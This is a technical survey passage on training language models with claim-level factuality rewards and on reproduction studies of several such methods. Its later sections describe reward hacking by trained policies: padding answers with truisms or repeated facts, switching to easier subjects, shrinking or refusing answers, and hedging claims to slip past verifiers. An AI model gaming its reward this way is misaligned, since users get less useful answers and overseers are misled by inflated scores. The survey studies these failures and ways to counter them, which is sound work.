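The idea predates GRPO. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used PPO and attached each reward to the last token of the text it judged. In one example answer, about boiling water at high altitude, the first sentence says that water takes longer to boil there and gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for a factual error. The second says that water boils at a lower temperature there and gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factual accuracy. The answer as a whole gets +0.3 for completeness, since missing information has no sentence to attach a reward to.

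Human raters comparing long answers preferred Wu and colleagues' model in 30.5% of comparisons and a model trained on a single preference score in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. This modest difference doesn't show that reward placement alone helped, because the two models also learned from different kinds of human feedback.

Their experiment on toxic language is a cleaner test. Two versions used the same toxicity detector, but one gave a single reward for the whole text and the other gave a reward after each sentence, based on how much that sentence changed the toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so only the placement of the rewards differed. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. However, toxic wording is easier to locate than a factual error,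 so the benefit for factual claims could be smaller.

*FactAlign* combines both levels using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on examples labelled good or bad. Its training loss has one part for whole answers and another, with twice the weight, for sentences. A sentence is labelled good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. In a single round of training, removing the sentence part lowered F1@100 from 77.1 to 73.1 and precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. But the sentence part made training unstable at times.

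Sentences are a practical unit because extractors rewrite claims, so a claim may not match any exact stretch of the answer. But a sentence with three true claims and one false one gets a single label. Liu and Wang avoid the matching problem by having the policy list its own claims, each with a confidence score. The reward then applies only to the words of the claims, not to the confidence scores. However, the reward is one total for the whole list, so a false claim gets the same advantage as the true ones.

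### Preference pairs from the same scores

Claim scores can also train a model offline, on answers collected and checked in advance. The usual method is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer *y*, let *d*(*y*) be the logarithm of its probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. The loss for a pair is

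−log *σ*(*β*[*d*(preferred) − *d*(rejected)])

Here *σ* is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. All the checking happens before training, so a slow checker is much less of a problem than in GRPO.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) scores each answer by the average truthfulness of its claims and prefers the answer with the higher score. It estimates truthfulness either from reference texts or from the model's own confidence. In a pilot experiment, *FLAME* (2024) used FActScore to rank ten biographies of each of 495 people and formed all 45 possible pairs per person, discarding ties.

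DPO uses only the order of each pair, so it treats a precision of 0.81 against 0.80 the same way as 0.90 against 0.20. The first gap could easily come from noise in claim extraction. Chen and colleagues therefore required a gap of more than 0.1. They sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts and, for each prompt, chose the pair with the largest gap among pairs of answers that differed in length by no more than 10%. This left 3,700 pairs.

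They matched lengths because an answer often becomes more accurate by leaving out false statements, which also makes it shorter. If the preferred answers are usually shorter, DPO can train the model to write less without teaching it anything about accuracy.

Answers matched for length can still differ in how much information they contain. For example, one 300-word answer might make 10 claims, all supported, while another makes 30, of which 24 are supported. Precision favors the first, 1.0 to 0.8, so the pair would teach the policy to prefer the answer with less than half as many supported claims. F1@*K* with *K* = 20 favors the second, 0.89 to 0.67. The formula used to rank the pairs therefore matters here just as it does in GRPO.

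A preferred answer can still contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO trains the model to produce them along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

Offline data also goes out of date as the policy changes. *FactAlign* collected and checked new answers between rounds of training. Its smallest model reached an F1@100 of 86.5 after three rounds, compared with 77.1 after one.

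## Measured gains from training on claim rewards

The earliest gains came from offline training. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) used DPO on claim scores to reduce false claims without human labels. In *FLAME* (2024), ordinary preference training lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's FActScore on biographies from 44.7% to 42.3%, while the factuality-aware version reached 47.9%. However, a supervised stage on the model's own answers to factual questions had already reached 49.5%, so the claim-based ranking that followed did not improve precision. *FactAlign* (2024) raised its smallest model's F1@100 by 24.8 points over three rounds, mostly by making the answers longer.

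### Putting the checker inside the training loop

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen and colleagues instead scored newly generated answers throughout training. They wanted to improve the factuality of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. On six benchmarks of long factual answers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning model QwQ similarly had 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that doesn't target factuality.

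They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and 7,000 synthetic questions. Llama 4, a larger model, wrote the questions in the style of two sets of examples: real user conversations and fact-seeking questions from the LongFact benchmark. (The researchers had first tried to pick factual questions out of real conversations, but a model could not sort them reliably.)

The researchers used the first 3,000 questions for supervised training. The starting model wrote ten answers to each question, each with a chain of thought, and was then trained on the answer with the highest precision. This taught it the format and gave GRPO a better starting point. GRPO then trained the model on the other 4,000 questions, with a reward of precision plus the small bonus for winning the judge's comparison. To compare methods, the researchers also trained a version with DPO instead of GRPO.

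| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised stage only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised stage, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised stage, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The GRPO model became more precise while making more supported claims. Its average answer had 5.5 more of them than the starting model's, and about half as many unsupported claims (10.8 instead of 22.1). DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters, was less precise and made only slightly more supported claims per answer (30.7).

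DPO and GRPO reached almost the same precision, so GRPO's advantage is its higher win rate. But the DPO pairs ranked answers by precision alone, whereas the GRPO reward also included the judge's preference. When Chen and colleagues ran GRPO on precision alone, the win rate was 43.5%. Online training may therefore explain about 6 points of the 17-point difference in win rate, and the judge's preference the other 11.

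An average win rate of 54.4% also means only that the answers were about as good as before. The average was higher because of LongFact, where the win rate was 65.2% and whose questions the training set was modeled on. The other five benchmarks averaged 52.3%. Precision rose most on Factory, a set of difficult questions that people had checked, from 22.2% to 54.8%, and supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2. Yet the judge preferred the trained model's answers there only 47.1% of the time.

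The judge, like the claim checker, was one model in training and another in testing. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B supplied the bonus during training, and GPT-4o judged the final answers. But no person checked the results, because of the cost.

### Replacing the search engine

KLCF, which Li and colleagues developed at Baidu, does its searching before training begins. It aims to train the policy to state as much as possible of the knowledge already in the starting model, and little else. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that claim-checking methods score the claims a model makes, but not whether it covers what a rich answer should contain. KLCF addresses this by using a list of verified facts for each prompt, drawn from the starting model's answers.

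During training, a model compares each answer with the list and marks every fact as consistent, contradictory or missing. Suppose the list for Marie Curie has ten facts, and an answer gets six right, gets one wrong and omits three. Its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and its precision on the list is 6/7, or about 0.86.

Li and colleagues also need to score claims that are not on the list, so they train a small truthfulness model on claims from the starting model that Wikipedia either supported or refuted. The truthfulness model scores any new claim from 0 to 1 without searching. Li and colleagues leave claims that Wikipedia could not settle out of the training data, so the truthfulness model, unlike VeriScore, does not learn to treat missing evidence as a sign of falsehood.

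The best mix weighted recall and list precision at 0.25 each and the average truthfulness score at 0.5. If the claims in the Curie answer average 0.70 for truthfulness, the answer's factual reward is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.70, or about 0.71. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and excessive length.

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-14B, a pretrained model not yet trained to act as an assistant. The table shows the results when Li and colleagues changed the reward. LongWiki tests long answers about Wikipedia topics, and its recall is based on the number of supported claims, up to a target of 32.

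| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| List of facts only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| FActScore with live retrieval | 54.8% | 53.2% | 47.3% | 54.7% |

The reward combines a truthfulness model with a list of facts, and neither is enough alone. Training with only the truthfulness model makes the policy cautious, and its LongWiki recall falls by almost half. Training with only the list of facts makes it cover more information but leaves it about as inaccurate as before. Training with both raises precision by 12 points and recall by 2. FActScore also rises at other model sizes, from 36.6% to 55.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 40.0% to 59.3% for the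 32-billion-parameter one.

The very high win rates should be read with caution, since almost any training that teaches a raw pretrained model to write like an assistant will produce answers that a judge prefers. Li and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, which is a harder test. FActScore rose by only 3.9 points, from 61.1% to 65.0%. On LongFact, precision rose from 78.8% to 80.8% and recall from 41.2% to 68.6%, and the judge preferred the new answers 97.6% of the time. Most of the improvement was additional supported material, and judges tend to prefer longer answers.

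A simpler reward came close to KLCF in another comparison, which started from a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding FActScore alone left that model's F1@64 on LongFact at about 50%. Adding a bonus for the number of claims raised it to 68.5%, compared with 69.2% for KLCF. The combined reward was slightly ahead on Factory, while KLCF did better on LongWiki and in the judge's comparisons. Much of KLCF's advantage over a pure precision reward seems to come from rewarding the number of claims.

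KLCF's clearer advantage is speed. In Li and colleagues' test, it scored an answer in 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.9 for a parallel version of VeriScore. Preparing the lists and the truthfulness model took about 20 hours, but later training runs can reuse them.

Two other papers use different sources for the reward. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer from retrieved documents, rewarding key pieces of information that several sources support. It reports higher factual recall and faithfulness. *Features as Rewards* (2026) takes its reward from a model's internal features. The trained policy produced 10% fewer hallucinations than the starting model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training also changed the model's predictions 10–20% more on unsupported text than on supported text, although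 this varied a lot between runs.

### What other groups could repeat

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods: FLAME, FactAlign, Chen and colleagues' online training, and two methods built for short questions, KnowRL and FAITH. They could not fully reproduce any of the five sets of results. They did not test KLCF.

Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method's own experiment as closely as possible, often using substitutes for unreleased data or models. FLAME beat ordinary preference training on biographies by 2.6 points, about half the published lead of 5.6. But the judge preferred FLAME's answers in only 37.7% of comparisons, compared with the published 51.2%. The released FactAlign model beat its starting model by 2.7 points of F1@100, but the FactAlign model they trained themselves, without the general preference data, lost 2.6 points. The original FactAlign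 experiment without those data had also ended in a small loss.

KnowRL's gain reproduced, but it meant very little. On 500 short factual questions, accuracy rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% in the released model. This measure counts only the questions a model answers, and the trained model declined to answer 93% of the 500. It got two questions right, compared with nine before training.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and scored the results with the same version of VeriScore, using about 490 biographies and 248 fact-seeking instructions from the Alpaca-Fact set.

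| Method | Precision on biographies | Precision on Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| Online training with the claim reward | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 10.1% |

FAITH has the best figure for biographies only because its answers are a word or so long, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. Among the methods that write full answers, only the online claim reward produced a significant gain, which was 1.7 points in F1@20 on biographies after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. That gain was no longer significant when they changed the target from 20 claims to 23.

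The online method also did worse on short questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the share the model declined to answer fell from 81% to 41%, and its accuracy on those it attempted fell from 18% to 9%. The supervised stage alone caused nearly all of this change, so the change is weak evidence about the claim reward's effect.

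Amatya and colleagues tested Chen and colleagues' method in a much smaller experiment than the original. They ran 400 of about 3,706 GRPO steps and trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, whereas the original run updated the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. Amatya and colleagues accept that their result shows the limits of a tenth of the training, not of the method itself.

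But the short run does not explain the whole difference. In the original experiment, the supervised stage alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on Alpaca-Fact. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 released examples for that stage, but precision barely changed, going from 35.1% to 35.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 61.6% on Alpaca-Fact. The adapter may be responsible, and so may the scoring, since the same untrained model got 25.9% on biographies in the original experiment and 35.1% in theirs.

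*Only Say What You Know*, from a third group, provides some support for the original result. To test its own method, the paper trained four models with Chen and colleagues' type of reward. It reports VeriScore's F1, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After training on the claim reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 |
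| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 |

Llama gained on all five benchmarks, but the two smaller Qwen3 models gained nothing. This may be because Qwen3 models already come with reasoning training, although the experiment did not test this.

The researchers' own method did better than training on the reward on all four models. VeriScore labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, GPT-5 rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps, and the model is then trained to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer. Llama scored 71.8 with this method. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, so the comparison may somewhat understate how well the reward works. If the result holds, claim verdicts can be at least as useful for building examples for a model to imitate as for scoring its attempts.

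A claim reward can probably raise Llama-3.1-8B's measured factuality substantially, since two separate groups have observed this. The experiments do not justify expecting a 23-point gain in precision on another model, or any clear gain from a short, cheap run. A full-length rerun of Chen and colleagues' recipe, with all weights trained and people checking a sample of the claims, would settle much of the disagreement. KLCF also needs an independent test, because its results come from the group that designed it.

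### What companies have disclosed

Companies that describe their claim checkers do not always say whether they use them to train models. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI presents its two claim graders as evaluation tools. It could have used similar graders in training, but the card's description of the evaluation is not evidence that it did. The Meta and Baidu experiments use claim-level rewards, but on open models for research, so they do not show how either company trains its products.

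*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model with 235 billion parameters that the Chinese company Baichuan trained this way and released. The model's predecessor was trained with rubric rewards. Once it met the common criteria, it began adding rarer clinical details for slightly more reward, which increased the risk of hallucination. Baichuan therefore added a claim checker to the rubric.

An 8-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate GPT-5, extracts the claims. A search agent then checks each claim against clinical guidelines and other medical sources and labels it supported, refuted or uncertain. Different answers to the same medical question repeat many of the same claims, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for identical or very similar claims. By late in training, it could reuse about 80% of verdicts, which cut outside searches by about 85%. Reusing verdicts this way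 can treat two claims with slightly different drug doses as the same claim, which is a serious mistake for a medical model. To limit the damage, Baichuan relies on a later step that groups similar claims and weights them.

The total reward is the rubric score minus a penalty for the share of refuted and uncertain claims. The penalty hardly applies while the rubric score is below 0.75, reaches half strength at 0.85, and nears full strength above 0.95. This is meant to let the model learn to give useful answers before punishing it for errors. But a higher rubric score can lead to a lower total. If a fifth of an answer's equally weighted claims are refuted or uncertain, a rubric score of 0.80 gives a total of about 0.78, while a rubric score of 0.90 gives only 0.72.

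Baichuan compared the finished model with a version that skipped the claim-based training.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the claim reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With the claim reward | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The claim reward cut both kinds of failed claim by nearly half and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. This result is encouraging, and it comes from a much larger model than those in the academic studies. However, Baichuan measured the improvement with a more careful version of the same checker, which used GPT-5 to extract claims and live searches in place of stored verdicts. Any type of error that the search agent misses would go undetected in both training and testing.

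Baichuan also probed the model's internal knowledge and compared it with the claims the model made. After the claim-based training, 44.9% of the model's refuted claims matched its internal knowledge, a larger share than before. Baichuan concludes that the training mainly stopped the model from contradicting its internal knowledge, and did not teach it new facts. Baichuan also describes the remaining errors as predominantly honest mistakes, but fewer than half of them matched the model's internal knowledge.

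## Padding, off-topic facts and shorter answers

A policy can raise its claim score in easier ways than getting more facts right. It can leave out claims it might get wrong, repeat a fact it reliably gets right, add statements true of almost anyone, or switch from the subject of the question to one on which it makes fewer errors. A checker that judges claims one at a time will miss all of these.

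### Saying less

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a variant of GRPO. The main part of the reward was 1 if a checker found support for every claim in an answer, and 0 otherwise. Both models learned to make fewer claims. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen3-4B. The last column is calculated from the other two.

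| Test | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |

On LongFact, the model made about eight fewer claims per answer after training, but only about two of those eight were unsupported, so the answers mostly lost good information. On biographies, the model halved the number of claims and still made more supported ones than before, so the cuts mostly removed errors. It also declined to answer about 30% of the biography questions. A shorter answer is therefore not always a hack, and counting the supported claims helps to show whether it is.

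Pham and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the usual reward for answering from supplied passages. The share of supported sentences rose from 87% to 99%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of text copied word for word from the passages rose from 39% to 73%. The model's score on a test of whether its answers contained the expected facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

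### Repetition and truisms

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To test how far a score can be gamed this way, they fine-tuned models to write bad biographies in two styles. The first style states truisms, such as that the person exists, has a name and can breathe. The second paraphrases a single likely fact, so that a footballer "plays football", "is a professional footballer" and "competes in football".

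Ordinary biographies from Mistral-7B, a small open model, had a FActScore of 54.0%. The same model scored 83.0% with truisms and 78.0% with repetition. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% with truisms but only 35.4% with repetition, probably because repetition helps only if the model can first state a correct fact about the person. These models learned from examples, not from a reward, so the experiment shows that padding can raise the score but not that reinforcement learning will produce such padding.

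All of the ratio formulas give a model an incentive to pad its answers with truisms. A truism is almost sure to pass the verifier, so its probability of passing is above the break-even point. If an answer has eight supported claims out of ten, adding ten truisms raises *F*/(*T* + 1) from 0.73 to 0.86.

Some checkers reward text that makes no claim. When Ramprasad and Wallace added the unfinished phrase "the document discusses" to the end of summaries, several models built to score factual consistency raised their scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as when people corrected real errors. A general language model with grading instructions barely changed its scores. The experiment did not train a policy against any of these checkers.

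### Changing the subject

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes was the lawyer who fought the US government's attempt to deport John Lennon. The model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and said that details about his work were not readily available. It then offered many correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it told the user almost nothing about Wildes.

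Amatya and colleagues found the same behavior in their short run of this method. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer got 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. For a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and got 0.84. For Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead and got 0.67.

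The answer did disclose that the model lacked information about Suarez, but that disclosure alone would have contained no claims and earned no reward. A real attempt at the biography might have had 9 supported claims out of 25, for a reward of 0.35. This run left out the 0.1 bonus for winning a judge's comparison, but even with it, the attempt would have earned less than half as much as the answer about garden designers.

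### What each part of the reward does

Chen and colleagues tested different combinations of the three terms in their reward: precision, detail, and relevance (the 0.1 bonus for winning the judge's comparison). The table gives averages over their six benchmarks.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
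| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When rewarded for precision alone, the model made more supported claims and fewer than half as many unsupported ones, yet the judge usually preferred the starting model's answers. Adding the detail term gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate in the table. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

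Precision and detail can both rise while answers get worse. The two trade off when the policy has to add harder facts about the same subject, but general facts are easy to add and almost unlimited. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims about a person, of which 10 have support. If the policy adds 20 correct claims about the person's profession, precision rises from 50% to 75% and the number of supported claims triples. The biography still has the same ten unsupported claims, and the reader has to go through twice as much text to find the same ten facts about the person.

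The numbers fit this explanation. The model trained with the detail term made 8.7 more claims per answer than the model trained on precision alone, and nearly all of the increase (8.3) was in supported claims. New facts about the subject of the question would probably have included more mistakes.

The detail term may not have caused much of that change, though. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more supported claim adds about 0.0064 to the precision term and only 0.0003 to the detail term at a weight of 0.01. Precision alone already rewarded padding, and some of the difference between the two models could be chance variation between training runs.

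Replacing the detail term with the relevance bonus raised the win rate to 54.4%, but precision was 1.6 points lower than with training on precision alone. With the bonus in place, adding a small detail weight produced 3.8 more supported claims while keeping the win rate above 50%. With ten times that weight, the model made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but the win rate fell to 45.7%. Some improvement in win rate was to be expected, even with different judges, because a judge's preference was part of both the reward and the test.

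### How much filler there is

Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. For each method that produces full answers, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained at least one filler claim, meaning a true claim that does not address the prompt. Giving no credit for irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the Alpaca-Fact instructions.

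These figures show that filler is common, but not that training on claim rewards caused it. When irrelevant claims stopped counting, the untrained model lost 6.8 points on biographies, while the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward lost 4.1. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained model lost 12.7 points and the trained model lost 15.3. The training run was also short, so the model had little time to learn to pad. Better evidence of a problem is that the trained model's biographies earned higher rewards on average when they contained more filler claims.

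The filter also removes many relevant claims. The two annotators who audited VeriScore's verdicts also checked the relevance labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed the label for 99% of the claims that the filter kept but only 55% of those it removed. They judged the other 45% relevant, even though they had been told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. Amatya and colleagues therefore treat the drops in precision as upper bounds.

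### Keeping only informative claims

Jiang and colleagues designed Core to remove truisms and repetition before the verifier checks the claims. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A model estimates the probability *p* of each extracted claim given these statements, and Core weights the claim by −ln *p*. The weight is near zero for a claim that tells the reader nothing new and rises the more surprising the claim is. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another.

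Suppose an answer about the astronaut Michael Collins contains the six claims below. The four about his work as a pilot come from an example by Jiang and colleagues. The other two claims and all the probabilities are illustrative.

| Claim | Probability | Weight | True? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins was a person. | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Collins was a pilot. | 0.02 | 3.9 | Yes | No |
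| Collins was the Command Module Pilot. | 0.001 | 6.9 | Yes | No |
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11. | 0.0001 | 9.2 | Yes | No |
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. | 0.00005 | 9.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Collins walked on the Moon. | 0.0001 | 9.2 | No | Yes |

Ordinary precision is 5/6, or 83%. But the most specific claim about Apollo 11 implies the three vaguer ones, so Core can select only one of the four and takes the one with the highest weight. Core also drops the truism and keeps the false claim about the Moon, which none of the others implies. Precision falls to 1/2, which is a fairer score for an answer that gets one thing right and one thing wrong.

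With Core, Mistral's score for truisms fell from 83.0% to 36.2%, and its score for repetition fell from 78.0% to 21.9%, while its score for ordinary biographies fell by only 4.4 points. GPT-2's score for truisms fell from 82.2% to less than 1%. Scores for ordinary answers fell more on medical questions, from 83.4% to 71.3%.

Core does not solve the other problems. Facts about immigration law are informative and need not repeat one another, so the Leon Wildes answer would pass both tests, although Jiang and colleagues can add a yes-or-no relevance judgment to the weights. An answer with one informative, correct claim still gets 100%. If the year in the Apollo 11 claim were wrong, Core would select that claim and give no credit for the three correct ones it implies. A policy trained on the score might therefore learn to leave out the year and become vaguer. The published experiments use Core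 only as a metric, so they don't show how strong this effect would be.

### Giving important claims more weight

Padding raises scores partly because every claim counts equally. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, give the example of an answer that says the solar system has nine planets and then correctly lists the eight real ones. The one wrong claim is the answer to the question, but it lowers precision only slightly.

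The VITAL metrics use a language model to label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether the claim is true. One metric measures precision on the vital claims alone, and another flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support.

To test the metrics, Wanner and colleagues made small changes to answers from GPT-4o, such as replacing "Apache" with "Sioux" in the opening sentence of an answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to. Across questions with a single answer, such changes lowered FActScore from 82.6% to 76.6%, while precision on vital claims fell further, from 72.8% to 48.7%. The flag marked 89.5% of the altered answers and 45.0% of the unaltered ones, some of which may have contained real errors.

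The method helped much less with open-ended requests such as biographies, where vital precision fell from 82.7% to 75.4% and FActScore fell from 83.6% to 78.8%. A biography has no single central fact, and the model labelled 11 of the 29 claims in an average open-ended answer as vital. Vital precision also failed to detect missing information, staying at about 72% when Wanner and colleagues deleted the key fact from single-answer responses. To detect the deletion, they needed a separate list of facts that a good answer should contain. Measured against that list, the share of vital facts covered fell from 52.4% to 27.5%.

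VITAL is also only a metric so far. As a reward, it would remove most of the benefit of adding easy background facts. But a policy could still avoid a difficult question by making no vital claims, so such answers would need a score of zero or a penalty for missing facts. Wanner and colleagues leave open how much more a vital claim should count than a minor one.

### What has worked in training

Several groups have changed the reward to discourage padding or short answers. Chen and colleagues' relevance bonus has the clearest published effect, but Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit when they repeated their short run with the bonus. The judge preferred the policy's answers about a third of the time, so the bonus contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. The run was too short to show that the bonus doesn't work, but it shows that a small bonus can have little influence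 when differences in precision are much larger.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to stop answers from shrinking. Their standard reward already deducted up to 0.2 when a judge found too little information in an answer, and the results in the first table include this penalty. They also tried a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the starting model's. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge rated the starting model's longer answers lower for their many errors. Finally, they rewarded the total number of claims, including false ones, as a fraction of the number in the starting model's answer. The policy wrote more, but it had the lowest accuracy of the three versions on all their long-answer tests.

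The checklist reward from Li and colleagues avoids that problem because only verified facts count toward recall. General facts about immigration law would not improve recall on a list of facts about Leon Wildes, but they could still raise the average truthfulness score.

Pham and colleagues first tried simple penalties against copying. A KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7% and answers still became shorter. A direct penalty on copied text cut copying to 12%, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. In both cases, the model avoided unsupported sentences by refusing questions or writing less instead of copying more.

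Their own method, which gives no credit for copied or empty sentences, worked better. A sentence counts as empty if the question alone supports it. For a question about a song, for example, "The song was released" earns nothing. Averaged over five test sets, the 9-billion-parameter model wrote 3.0 supported sentences of its own per answer, up from 2.2, and the share of empty sentences fell from 28% to 13%. Without the test for empty sentences, that share was 19%, and the error rate on one set of expert questions was 7.5%, compared with 3.7% for the full method. Across four models, two judges rated the trained models' answers about equal to those of the starting models.

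This is good evidence that a reward can discourage copying and truisms without making answers shorter. But it relies on supplied passages, which limit how far an answer can stray from the subject and still be supported. The trained models also refused less often when the passages did not contain the answer, and in those cases the judge preferred the starting model's refusal.

Rubric rewards can also encourage padding. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies a similar idea to them, requiring each part of an answer to be necessary as well as correct. It reports that this method balances rubric coverage and overall quality better than other rubric-based methods do.

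## Vague, hedged and uncheckable claims

A policy can make an uncertain claim safer instead of dropping it, for example by replacing a birth date with a decade or a century, or by writing that someone "may have been" born on a certain day. How much this raises the reward depends partly on how the reward scores undetermined claims, which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

### Three rules for undetermined claims

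A reward can count undetermined claims as false, as VeriScore does, so the score is the fraction of all claims that are supported. It can count them as harmless, so the score is the fraction of all claims that the evidence does not contradict. Or it can leave them out, so the score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and contradicted claims.

Suppose a policy writes biographies of 100 little-known composers. It gets the exact birth date right half the time, the decade 80% of the time, and the century almost always. A search finds the real date for 60 of the composers, and the policy is equally accurate about the other 40. Suppose also that the verifier marks "may have been born on 12 March 1843" as supported if it finds that date and as undetermined otherwise, on the grounds that a claim with "may" is hard to refute. The table shows the results if the policy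 uses the same style of wording for all 100 composers.

| Wording | Supported | Contradicted | Undetermined | Score if undetermined is false | Score if harmless | Score if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 12 March 1843 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Born in the 1840s | 48 | 12 | 40 | 48% | 88% | 80% |
| Born in the nineteenth century | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| May have been born on 12 March 1843 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30% | 100% | 100% |

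The century gets the top score under every rule, and it would with other numbers too. Anyone born on 12 March 1843 was also born in the 1840s and in the nineteenth century, so the vaguer claim is always at least as likely to be true. If the verifier handles both equally well, a reward that only counts verdicts never gives an exact date more than a vaguer version of it.

If undetermined claims count as false, "may have been" scores the same as the plain date, so hedging gains nothing. Under the other two rules, the hedged date scores as well as giving only the century, even though the date is wrong half the time. These scores also depend on the verifier. One that ignores the "may" and checks the date would treat the hedge like the plain claim, and one that accepts anything possible would give it 100% under every rule.

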